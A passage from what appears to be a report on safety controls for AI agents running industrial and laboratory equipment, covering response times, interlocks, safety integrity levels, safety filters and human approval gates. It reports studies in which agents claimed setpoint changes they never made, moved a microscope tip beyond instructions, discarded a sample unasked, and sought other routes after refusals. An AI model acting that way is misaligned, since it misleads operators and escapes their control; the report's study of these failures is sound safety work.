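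A simple example shows the size of that error. An object at 80°C in a room at 20°C cools at a rate of 10 per cent of the temperature difference per minute, which is initially 6°C a minute. Calculating ten minutes of cooling in a single step gives a drop of 60°C, to 20°C. The correct answer is about 42°C, because cooling slows as the object approaches room temperature. In the study, too, such errors grew as the model predicted further ahead, so a simulation is a better source for these predictions than the model's own arithmetic.

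Suppose an agent checks the tank's level once a minute and needs five 13-second rounds of reasoning and tool calls, or about a minute in all. A motorised valve takes another minute to close.

| Minutes | Operator | Agent, motorised valve | Agent, hand valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis and decision | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Closing the valve | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Remaining at 0.25 metres a minute | 2 | 9 | 6 |
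| Remaining at 0.5 metres a minute | −4 | 3 | 0 |

In this example, the agent would save the tank at either rate with a motorised valve. If it has to send a field operator to the hand valve, it has no margin at the faster rate, however fast the model runs. A motorised valve would also save a control-room operator 3 minutes, but at the faster rate they would still be a minute late unless they closed it before diagnosing the fault.

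Some of the remaining time can go to checking the plan. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), checks against fixed rules take almost no time, while simulations are slow enough to allow only a few attempts. If each attempt at the tank took 13 seconds of reasoning and a minute of simulation, the agent could make seven attempts in 9 minutes but only two in 3. The tutorial therefore recommends rejection messages that state which limit the plan broke, by how much and through which actuator. It describes models running in the cloud as suitable for decisions that can wait tens of seconds.

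The remaining time also limits how long the agent can wait for a person's approval, to 9 minutes at the original rate and 3 at the faster one. An operator at the next desk could easily answer in 3 minutes, but one who is asleep, in a meeting or dealing with another alarm may not. Published measurements mostly cover the machine's share of the delay and give little evidence of how long agents wait for people.

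Most companies have had little reason to make agents fast. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that the most common limit on an agent's total response time was in the range of minutes, and that only 5 of 20 detailed case studies needed a response in real time. Many of those agents do office work that would take a person hours, so a five-minute response is quick. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how fast an agent could be if it were designed to protect a plant.

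### Why agents write scripts

Some operations are too fast for an agent to direct step by step. Suppose a valve releases 2 litres a second into a vessel, and the agent has to stop the flow at 30 litres. If the agent sends the order to close the valve at 30 litres and it arrives 13 seconds later, the vessel receives an extra 26 litres. So the agent writes a short program that reads the flow meter 20 times a second and closes the valve when the total reaches 30 litres. The program responds within a twentieth of a second, so the vessel receives at most about a tenth of a litre extra, plus whatever passes while the valve closes. Writing the program may take several seconds, but the agent does this before the valve opens.

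The script checks only the conditions that the agent thought of when writing it. If the flow meter sticks at zero, the total never reaches 30 and the valve stays open. An agent watching the vessel's weight could notice it rising while the meter showed no flow, but the script won't compare the two unless the agent included that check. In this respect the script resembles MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, except that the agent may have written it a minute earlier, without the review and testing that aircraft software normally receives.

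The agent may not be watching either, because many tools return nothing until the script has finished. Until then, the agent can't see the problem or stop the script. If the script runs in the background and the agent can interrupt it, the agent still needs perhaps 13 seconds to react, during which another 26 litres enter the vessel. The overlong shakes at the Boston College microscope were a related problem, which a human expert had to correct.

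A few limits make such scripts much safer. This one could close the valve after 20 seconds whatever the meter shows, or sooner if the weight and the meter disagree or a reading stops updating. The 20-second limit caps the spill at 10 litres even if every sensor fails, provided the valve still works. Saving a script for reuse, as the system in *LMPVC and Policy Bank* can do, gives people time to inspect and test it. But the saved script keeps the assumptions the agent made when writing it. If a new valve releases 4 litres a second, the same 20-second limit would allow a much larger spill.

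### Which dangers suit which controller

A short circuit in a motor can do damage in a fraction of a second, and the right response is always to cut the power. A fixed automatic device should do this, because no judgement is needed and neither a person nor an agent could act in time. Fixed responses also suit many slower dangers. An operator has minutes to respond to an overflowing tank, but if closing the inlet is always safe, waiting for a judgement only adds risk.

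A fast learned controller has an advantage when danger develops quickly and the right response depends on many readings at once. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, tested one on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, an experimental fusion machine that holds hot gas in a magnetic field. A disturbance called a tearing instability can end the experiment within a fraction of a second. The controller predicted how likely an instability was and adjusted the heating and the shape of the gas to keep the risk low while maintaining high pressure. A rule that switched off the heating would have prevented the instability but also ended the experiment. A learned controller still needs fixed limits, because it acts so fast that it may issue many bad commands before anyone notices when conditions differ from those in its training.

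Agents are suited to dangers that leave at least a few minutes to respond, where the evidence is already in the data but scattered across many readings, alarms and documents. They could, for example, detect a slow loss of pump efficiency or work out which of 275 alarms came first. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* also places the language model in a layer above simple, fast controllers, but notes that nobody has yet formally analysed whether radio networks remain stable with a language model in the control loop.

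A person is the better choice when the deciding evidence isn't in the data, as with a grinding bearing, or when the remedy requires manual work. Gathering that evidence and doing that work both take time, so people suit dangers that leave many minutes or hours, and they do much better if alarms aren't sounding continually during that time. An operator can also help with a faster danger by deciding beforehand what the automatic response should be.

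One tank can use several of these arrangements. Suppose an automatic device closes the motorised valve when the water is a metre below the rim. If the water is rising at 0.5 metres a minute, this leaves 2 minutes before it overflows, and the valve takes 1 minute to close. At the original rate, the device acts 8 minutes after the alarm. An agent that controls the motorised valve would normally have closed it by then, and could use 5 of those minutes to ask a person first. An operator who takes the usual 10 minutes to reach the hand valve would find the inflow already stopped, which loses some production but prevents the overflow.

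## Limits and interlocks that act without judgement

The device that closes the tank's motorised valve follows a limit that engineers set in advance. A fixed limit stops a dangerous command from either an operator or an AI controller, whether the sender had the wrong goal or the wrong facts.

### From a speed limit to a separate safety system

Engineers usually program the mildest limits into the PLC that runs the pump. A range limit might keep the motor's speed between 30 and 100 per cent, because a pump that turns too slowly moves too little water to cool itself. A rate limit might let the speed change by no more than 5 per cent a second, to avoid pressure surges in the pipe. Start conditions block the motor until the outlet valve is open, the basin holds enough water and ten minutes have passed since the last start. An interlock stops the running pump if the water level gets too high.

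A relief valve protects a vessel mechanically. A spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the vessel exceeds a set value, and the fluid then pushes the valve open and escapes. The valve needs no electricity, sensor or software, so no command from an AI controller can override it. The valve can still clog or stick, and the escaping fluid needs somewhere safe to go, which it did not have at Milford Haven.

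For serious hazards, plants add safety instrumented functions. Each uses a sensor, a logic unit and an actuator to bring the equipment to a safe state with a specified reliability. On the tank, these could be a second level sensor, a small dedicated computer and a second inlet valve. IEC 61508 covers such systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to process plants. Both emphasize separating the safety function from normal control, because a fault in normal control is often the reason the plant needs protection.

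The case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, shows why it can help to keep interlocks separate from the control software. The machine's X-ray mode used an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one in its electron mode, and a metal part had to be in the beam's path to spread the radiation. An earlier model had hardware interlocks that blocked the strong beam unless the parts were in position, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Investigators later found one of the same software errors in the earlier model, where it had blown fuses but the interlocks had prevented any overdose.

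### How reliable a safety function has to be

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability that it fails when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
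| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

For functions that act more often or continuously, the standard instead uses the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. That chance is between one in 100,000 and one in a million at level 1, and between one in 100 million and one in a billion at level 4.

Most of the risk comes from failures that stay hidden until somebody tests the function or the plant needs it. For a simple function with one sensor and one valve, the probability is roughly

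P(failure when needed) = λ × T / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. The division by two reflects the fact that a failure at a random moment stays hidden for half the interval on average. With one such failure per hundred years and a test every year, the result is 0.005, which falls in level 2. If the plant tests the function only every four years, the result is 0.02 and the same hardware drops to level 1. A good figure is not sufficient, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and check the function.

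### When layers multiply

Engineers combine such figures in a layer-of-protection analysis. Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks open 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm in time on 1 occasion in 10, which is the best figure that HSE's guidance accepts for an ordinary alarm. The safety function fails on 5 occasions in 1,000. The tank then overflows

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 times a year

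or once in 20,000 years. A company with 1,000 such tanks could expect an overflow every 20 years. If the company's own limit were 0.00001 a year, it would need to reduce the risk by a further factor of five.

The multiplication is valid only if each layer can prevent the overflow alone, and if the layers fail independently of each other and of the event that started the trouble. Suppose the alarm and the safety function share a level sensor that fails 4 times in 1,000. The alarm's overall chance of failure is still 0.1 and the safety function's is still 0.005, but a failed sensor disables both. The chance that both fail rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0041, and the tank overflows about once in 2,400 years.

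Protective layers that share no parts can still fail for the same reason. At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, poor maintenance had weakened two layers. On 11 December 2005, a level gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, so the alarms that relied on it never sounded. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but it failed because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The petrol overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. According to the British authorities' report, *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year. Most of those failures did no harm, but a calculation that assumed one failure in ten years would have been badly wrong.

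### What an AI controller could count for

IEC 61511 limits how much a plant may rely on a control system that doesn't meet the requirements for safety functions. Engineers may count such a system as a layer of protection that reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most. When its failure could cause an accident, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). These rules would normally apply to an AI controller that runs a process plant. If the controller can detect a stuck valve and close another, engineers could count this as reducing risk by a factor of 10, provided the company can show that it works that reliably.

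Counting the agent as well as the operator would cut the calculated frequency to once in 200,000 years, but doing so would rarely be justified. Both usually respond to the same alarm from the same sensor, and an operator who thinks the agent is handling an alarm may not investigate it.

To claim a risk reduction of more than a factor of 10, a developer would have to build the AI controller to the standard for a safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists using artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" for safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A developer may still do so but has to justify the choice. A language model would be particularly hard to justify, because the standard relies on a full specification and predictable behaviour. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, discusses AI in safety functions but sets no requirements that a product could meet.

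The same calculation shows how an AI controller could make overflows more frequent even when the protection works as designed. Suppose that five times a year it issues a command that would overflow the tank, whereas the valve used to stick once in ten years. With the same operator and the same safety function, the tank overflows 5 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0025 times a year, or once in 400 years instead of 20,000. A plant that lets AI experiment freely because an interlock will catch its mistakes is placing frequent demands on protection that it counted on for rare events.

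### A filter that changes a command as little as possible

An interlock stops a machine completely, while a safety filter sits between the controller and the equipment and changes a proposed action only as much as safety requires. Ames and colleagues describe a widely used version of the filter in *Control Barrier Functions: Theory and Applications* (2019).

Let x be the state of the equipment and h(x) a measure of its distance from danger, which is zero at the edge of the safe set and positive inside it. If the AI proposes an action u₀, the filter chooses the action u that

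minimises ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

where dh/dt is how fast the distance would change under u, according to a model of the equipment, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets the equipment approach the edge quickly when it is far away but ever more slowly as it gets closer, so it never crosses. If u₀ already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

For the tank, suppose the level must stay at or below 3.6 metres. The pump raises it by u metres a minute, and water leaving the tank lowers it by 0.02. With h = 3.6 − x and α = 0.1, the condition becomes

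u ≤ 0.02 + 0.1 × (3.6 − x)

An AI controller that keeps asking for 0.06 gets the following:

| Water level | Highest permitted inflow | Inflow after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 metres | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3.4 metres | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3.6 metres | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 3.6 metres, inflow equals outflow and the water stops rising. An ordinary interlock at the same level would have stopped the motor, and restarting it later would have caused wear.

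The guarantee holds only if the filter has an accurate level reading and an accurate model. If the sensor under-reads by 40 centimetres, as the drifting sensor did after 40 days, the filter stops the rise only at a true level of 4.0 metres, which is the rim if the tank is 4 metres deep. If somebody closes the outlet but the model still includes an outflow of 0.02 metres a minute, the water rises slowly towards 3.8 metres. An interlock at 3.7 metres with its own sensor is worth keeping because it would catch both errors.

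Engineers can build in a margin for errors of known size. If the level may be wrong by 5 centimetres and the outflow by 0.005 metres a minute, the filter lowers the permitted inflow by 0.01 metres a minute. This margin does not cover an unexpected 40-centimetre drift.

A safe action must also still be available. If a vessel keeps warming by 8°C after its heater stops, a filter that keeps it below 100°C must stop the heater before the vessel reaches 92°C. The safe set therefore has to exclude states from which no action can prevent the damage. Limits can also conflict. If a failing pump is a furnace's only cooling, running the pump breaks one limit and stopping it breaks another. A filter can't resolve this conflict unless somebody has already decided which limit matters more.

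### The limits that laboratories give to agents

Laboratories that connect language models to instruments tend to use simpler limits, perhaps because few have a good enough model of their equipment. *The Agentic AI Kerr Lab* (2026) describes AgentKerr, a system that lets agents run a microscope for viewing magnetic patterns. A fixed configuration, which the agent cannot change, limits values, step sizes, waiting times and pulse lengths. A similar limit on duration could have stopped the overlong shakes at the Boston College microscope. AgentKerr operates the microscope by replaying modified versions of a researcher's recorded mouse and keyboard actions. It checks the result by reading the screen, which may not match what the instrument has done.

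Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, the specification behind the Genentech trial, puts safety limits in each device's driver, the software that translates between the device and a computer. A driver offers simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The user describes the device in ordinary language, directly or by answering an agent's questions, and can include facts such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver then generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver enforces.

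*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a 2026 blog post that compares the trial partners' accounts, reports that the limits at the Janelia research campus in Virginia prevent an agent from using enough laser power to bleach a sample. QuEra, the quantum-computing company, says its limits and emergency stops work at the hardware interface, independently of the model. That is the right design, because a limit that depended on the model's reasoning would fail whenever that reasoning failed.

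It is still unclear how well the drivers enforce limits in general. At the end of August, noze found no public specification, no set of tests for checking a driver and no written security model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* points out that the announcement gives no details on how the system checks users' identities or protects the drivers from tampering. Anyone who could alter a driver might be able to remove its limits. A user who describes a device from memory may also forget a limit.

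### Six faults out of six

The best public evidence on the standard's safety comes from Carnegie Mellon University. According to noze, researchers there connected a liquid-handling robot, an optical reader, a robotic arm and several cameras, which were spread across three computers with incompatible interfaces. The reader's software had no programming interface, so the system had to operate it through the screen. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours instead of the usual several weeks.

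The researchers then induced six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved.

This is a sensible test, and many laboratory accidents probably begin with a plate in the wrong place. But all six faults were present before the start, so the researchers in effect tested start conditions and not faults that develop during a movement. None of the faults involved a sensor that gave a believable but wrong reading. Six faults is also a small sample. A system that blocked only 61 per cent of faults would still block all six in a random test about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence, the system would have to block 299 faults without a miss. Research for the NRC also used deliberate faults to estimate what share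 of faults a digital control system handles, and it listed unknown failure modes as a remaining problem for such systems.

Later in the Carnegie Mellon trial, the agent measured how a response changed with concentration, using a dye in place of a drug. It judged the curve too poor, discarded the plate and repeated the experiment with the highest concentration halved, without asking anyone. The researchers had designed it to do this, and an expert might well have done the same. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that limits that protect the machines don't protect the experiment. If the plate had held a unique sample, the agent could have thrown it away without any device exceeding its limits.

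### Sixty-one commands at an air-handling plant

In the live runs in *Narrow and Deep*, agents faced such limits on industrial equipment. Joo and Kim gave each agent a goal, such as raising the temperature of the test chamber by 0.6°C, and allowed it to change one setpoint. They didn't tell the agent which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn both from refusals.

The layer of fixed checks tested, in order, whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the new change met the limits on its size, the total change and the time since the last change. If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and recorded it.

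The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that the agents sent it in 14 runs. Fifteen of the refused commands named the wrong setpoint, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. All setpoint changes went through the layer.

Not all 25 refused commands were dangerous. In 11 cases the agent tried to change the temperature of the chilled water, which the plant's own documents recommend adjusting together with the supply air. The agent could also discover the limits only by trying commands, which made refusals more likely. That is acceptable with a software check that refuses a command before anything happens, but it would be a bad habit with an interlock that trips a running machine.

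The limits also restricted how much the agent could warm the chamber. The chamber warmed by only 0.15 to 0.2°C for each degree of change in the supply air, and the agent could change the supply air by 3°C in total. This allowed a rise of about 0.5°C, a little less than the goal but enough to reach the target band, which began at 0.3°C. In one run, the agent kept requesting further increases after reaching the limit, and the run ended after five refusals in a row.

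In another run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with readback values. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved and blamed the plant. Agents reported changes they had not made in at least four of the 14 runs.

Two language models judged whether the agents' factual claims were supported by what the agents had just read. Between 24 and 68 per cent of the claims in a run were unsupported for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model used in most of the runs, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges, but the other judge's figures were very similar. Showing GLM-5.2 current readings at every turn, and asking again when it answered without using a tool, seems to have helped, although its shares of unsupported claims remained above 30 per cent.

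The layer worked properly throughout, because there was no command to refuse. The run with the five invented changes caused no harm, since the chamber was only slightly cool. But if a furnace had needed more cooling, an operator relying on the agent's account would have believed the cooling was on its way. A safety layer that blocks harmful commands can't supply a missing one. Its log can at least show that the command was never sent, and Joo and Kim recommend using that log, not the agent's account, as the record of what happened.

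### A microscope agent that exceeded its instructions

Older models sometimes did more than they were asked to do. In *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave four models control of an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip on a flexible arm called a cantilever. The models were 2024 versions of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The test had 100 tasks, each tried three times.

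The journal version, *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, gives error rates of 29 per cent for GPT-4o and between about 52 and 67 per cent for the other models. Most of GPT-4o's errors were faulty code. In 5.7 per cent of its trials, or about 17 of 300, it failed to follow instructions. (The preprint gives 15 per cent, which doesn't fit its own total.) In one case GPT-4o was told only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in ways that could have damaged it. The researchers call this "sleepwalking" and observed it in other models too.

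The researchers responded by dividing the microscope's functions into two groups. A small coding error in critical functions, such as laser alignment and factory calibration, could seriously damage the instrument, so the researchers withheld the documentation for these functions from the agent. Withholding documentation is a weaker safeguard than a driver that refuses the command, because a model may still remember or guess the command. The other group included moving the tip, which stayed open to the agent because almost every experiment requires it. The new restriction therefore would not have prevented the risky tip movements. The researchers considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because waiting for people would slow the experiments down.

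It is unclear how often current models would exceed such instructions. A later study involving some of the same researchers, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), connected agents to an atomic force microscope for some tasks. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 per cent of 619 tasks. But this study examined how agents reason about results, so it didn't retest the earlier finding about instructions.

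A model's knowledge of safety rules is a poor substitute for limits. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models, including GPT-5, on hazards in laboratory scenes. Scores on multiple-choice safety questions poorly predicted how safely a model would act in a laboratory, and much depended on whether it noticed the hazard.

### What limits miss

A limit can be correct for each command and still permit a harmful series of commands. The pump's start condition requires ten minutes between starts, which allows 144 starts a day. An AI controller that starts the pump forty times a day passes every check but wears out the motor. Claude's retries in the foaming protein solution at Genentech are a real example, since each attempt was permitted but made more bubbles. Limits on totals help, as at the air-handling plant, but someone has to foresee the need for each one.

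Combinations are harder still, because opening either of two valves alone may be safe, while opening both connects a high-pressure vessel to a tank that can't withstand the pressure. A plant with 20 valves, each open or shut, has 1,048,576 possible combinations, too many to review by hand. A filter that predicts the pressure could reject the dangerous ones without a list of them, provided its model includes the connection between the vessel and the tank.

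A false reading can defeat a limit as easily as it can mislead a controller. In *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*, Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) analysed what could go wrong when people and AI share control of a nuclear plant. The causes they identified on the AI side include wrong or missing sensor feedback and wrong assumptions in the software. An interlock that relies on the same sensor or assumption would fail at the same time. Nuclear engineers address this with defence in depth, which means using several different defences against the same hazard so that one error is less likely to defeat them all.

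Some dangers do not show up in the readings that limits and interlocks act on. A grinding bearing, for example, can produce normal readings, so a restart passes every start condition. A rule against all restarts would also prevent the many machines with sound bearings from restarting.

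## Human approval of proposed actions

An approval gate can cover some cases that fixed limits miss. When an AI controller proposes to restart a machine, it must wait for an authorised person to accept or refuse, and that person may know the machine was grinding. The gate prevents damage only if the person examines the request closely enough to use that knowledge.

### The parts of an approval

Suppose an agent is about to start the tank's pump after a repair. A fixed rule, such as "ask before the first start after maintenance", can trigger a request for human approval. So can a program that estimates the risk of each command, or the agent's own decision to ask. The last is the least reliable, because an agent that overlooks a danger has no reason to ask about it.

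The message "Start the pump?" gives the operator little information for judging the action. A more useful request shows the exact command, the position of each valve and when that position was read. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, suggests also showing whether the user can undo the action.

The operator needs enough time to look at this evidence, but an approval can also stay valid too long. If the operator approves the pump start at 9:00 and the agent sends the command at 11:00, the basin may have emptied. The approval should lapse after a few minutes, or the software should check the start conditions again just before the pump runs.

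If nobody answers a request for approval, the proposed action normally stays on hold. When that delay could itself cause damage, as with a pump that cools a furnace, engineers have to decide in advance what happens instead. For example, the request could go to a second person, or an automatic system could bring the equipment to a safe state.

The record should include who answered, what the screen showed and how long the answer took. If someone approves a page of valve positions after one second, they probably didn't read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents commonly look for another route after a refusal. An agent refused permission to start a pump could get the same result by raising the level setpoint. A refusal should therefore cover every command that has the effect the operator wants to prevent.

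### Actions, plans, ranges and exceptions

A person can approve more or less at a time:

| What the person approves | Example at the tank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | Every start, stop and change of speed | Many requests, most of them harmless |
| A whole plan | Tonight's sequence of starts and stops | Conditions may change before a later step |
| An operating range | Any level between 1.5 and 3.4 metres this week | Permitted actions can add up to harm |
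| Nothing in advance (intervention by exception) | The operator steps in if something looks wrong | The operator has to notice in time |

*PACE-SIMS* (2026) describes plan approval for an instrument that fires ions at a surface to determine its composition. The researcher tells the agent the scientific question, the data quality required and how to correct problems during the run. The agent then drafts a plan, which humans must approve in two reviews before anything runs. In the first, they check whether the planned measurements are right for the question. Agreeing on corrections in advance is sensible because an agent whose plan fails at night would otherwise have to improvise or wake somebody.

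People seem to examine plans more critically than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39 per cent of its plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Some of the difference probably reflects taste, since users can reject a safe plan in favour of a different design.

Setting a range or a rule in advance didn't improve protection in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), though it should save attention. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who decided whether to approve each action blocked 59.6 per cent of those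 seven. Those who first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action blocked about 20 percentage points less.

The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of 140 to "ask", which only postponed the decision. When the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two times in three. An engineer who sets a speed range for a familiar pump should do better, but the range saves attention only if the controller can apply it without asking the engineer to decide again.

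Intervention by exception requires someone to keep watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. It also describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that lets a person change a proposed action before it runs. The operator could then let the pump start, but at a lower speed.

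### A gate that runs the program in simulation first

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that leaves very little for a person to approve. The experiment, at Duke University, holds a calcium ion and a charged molecule in an oscillating electric field while lasers cool and measure the ion. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes new control programs for the experiment, so there is no fixed list of programs to review beforehand.

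A filter sits between the agent and the control system. It passes on a request only if the request has a token, a permit that fits its exact contents. To obtain one automatically, a program has to pass two checks:

1. The filter searches the text of the program for forbidden constructs, such as commands to the computer's operating system.
2. A simulation runs the program without touching the apparatus and lists every frequency, voltage and pulse it would produce. The filter compares each with limits that the operator has set for that device.

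If every value is within its limit, the filter issues a single-use token. If any value exceeds its limit, the filter blocks the program. If the simulation can't reach a clear result, the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person.

A person must also approve sensitive operations. These are mainly operations that risk irreversible damage to the hardware, but they also include switching off the field that holds the ions, which releases them all and means loading new ones. The operator can allow such an operation several times and can withdraw the permission later. Instruments that the simulation doesn't cover, such as a generator that drives a magnetic coil, also need a person's approval. The filter refuses any program that would operate the oxygen valve, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies calcium atoms. A log that nobody can edit afterwards records every decision.

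The researchers attacked the filter on a second apparatus, at the University of Maryland, with 1,932 test programs and about 250 tests of its internal parts. The filter refused every ordinary command that exceeded a limit, even when a program exceeded it gradually through repeated steps. It also approved all 631 realistic calibration programs. This result would make a false refusal rate above about 0.5 per cent unlikely if those programs were a random sample of what agents write, but they were prepared for the test. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run to see what agents write in normal use.

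Some programs got past the checks. The search for forbidden constructs can miss one in an unusual form, and the simulation doesn't reproduce every feature of every device. For convenience, the researchers also left it possible for a separate tool to run a file before any review. The paper is inconsistent about devices for which the operator has set no limits. It says the filter blocks them, but its summary of the tests lists them among those that pass.

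The simulation returns zero for every measurement of the ion's light, so it would never test a command that a program issues only when it detects light. The filter therefore rejects programs that it recognises as depending on a measurement. This suits the calibrations in the study, which fix their commands beforehand, but it would exclude much of what a plant controller does. An approved program also stays approved after the operator tightens a limit, unless the operator cancels the approval by hand.

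The filter checks only whether a program respects the limits, so a pointless experiment can pass. The operators helped most by giving advice. While trying to cancel magnetic interference from the mains supply, the agent kept adjusting two settings after this had stopped helping, and repeatedly declared the work finished. Operators redirected it. If they had only issued tokens, they would have protected the apparatus but left the agent stuck. The same model later answered the technical questions correctly when the researchers asked them one at a time.

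### One approval for about sixty movements

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes a particle accelerator that relies more heavily on people, the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California. It supplies more than 40 experimental stations with intense light, mostly X-rays, and any interruption of the beam causes a delay of at least 30 minutes. An agent there turns a request in plain language into a complete plan, which an operator can inspect or change before any step runs. The laboratory also requires an operator's approval whenever a program would write to the control system.

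In the main demonstration, a user asked for a program that would move adjustable magnets from their widest gap to their narrowest and back, in 30 steps each way, while measuring the size of the beam. One approval of that program covers about 60 movements of each magnet. Preparing the measurement took a few minutes instead of several hours, and the measurement itself took about an hour. However, an operator who receives a finished program misses the chance to learn what it does by writing it, and has to find any mistakes in code they have never seen.

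At Duke, software works out a program's effects and people see only a few requests. This is possible because the laboratory has a detailed simulation. At Berkeley, people review everything that would change the machine. Hellert and colleagues report that the system upheld the facility's safety rules throughout. They don't report how many programs operators refused, or whether anyone tested them with a dangerous program, so the demonstration gives little evidence of how well the operators checked programs.

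### Why attention and skill fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of supervising automatic systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators who no longer control the process by hand lose the skill to do so, along with some of the knowledge they need to judge whether the automation is working properly. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

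Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental evidence in 2010. They found that people check an automatic system less when other tasks compete for their attention, which researchers call complacency. People also show automation bias, a tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and to miss problems it doesn't report. An operator may follow a wrong recommendation to start a pump, or may overlook a leak because the system raised no alarm. Complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Practice alone didn't overcome complacency, and training and instructions didn't prevent automation bias.

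Some of the clearest measurements of how people judge AI suggestions come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

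Other studies suggest a smaller effect. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong computer advice raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 per cent. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task and on how much reason people have to trust the system.

Some evidence also suggests that people can lose skill after they start using AI. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI in some examinations. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of the colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent after it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall.

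Control rooms face the same risk. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues warn in *Managing the unexpected* (2025) that automation can leave operators uninvolved until an alarm sounds, when they suddenly become essential. In their experiment with 92 people, mostly engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant, some data that a control system can already record, such as reaction times and which displays an operator opens, helped predict whether people would respond correctly. A plant might use such data to notice that an approver has stopped checking, although experienced operators may behave differently from students in a simulator.

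### What users of agents let through

Coding agents have produced much more data on approvals than industrial ones, because they request approval so often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The 97 per cent approval rate for single actions is weak evidence of this, because nearly all the requests may have been safe. If 10 in 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous, an approver who makes no mistakes still approves 99.9 per cent of the proposals.

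In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

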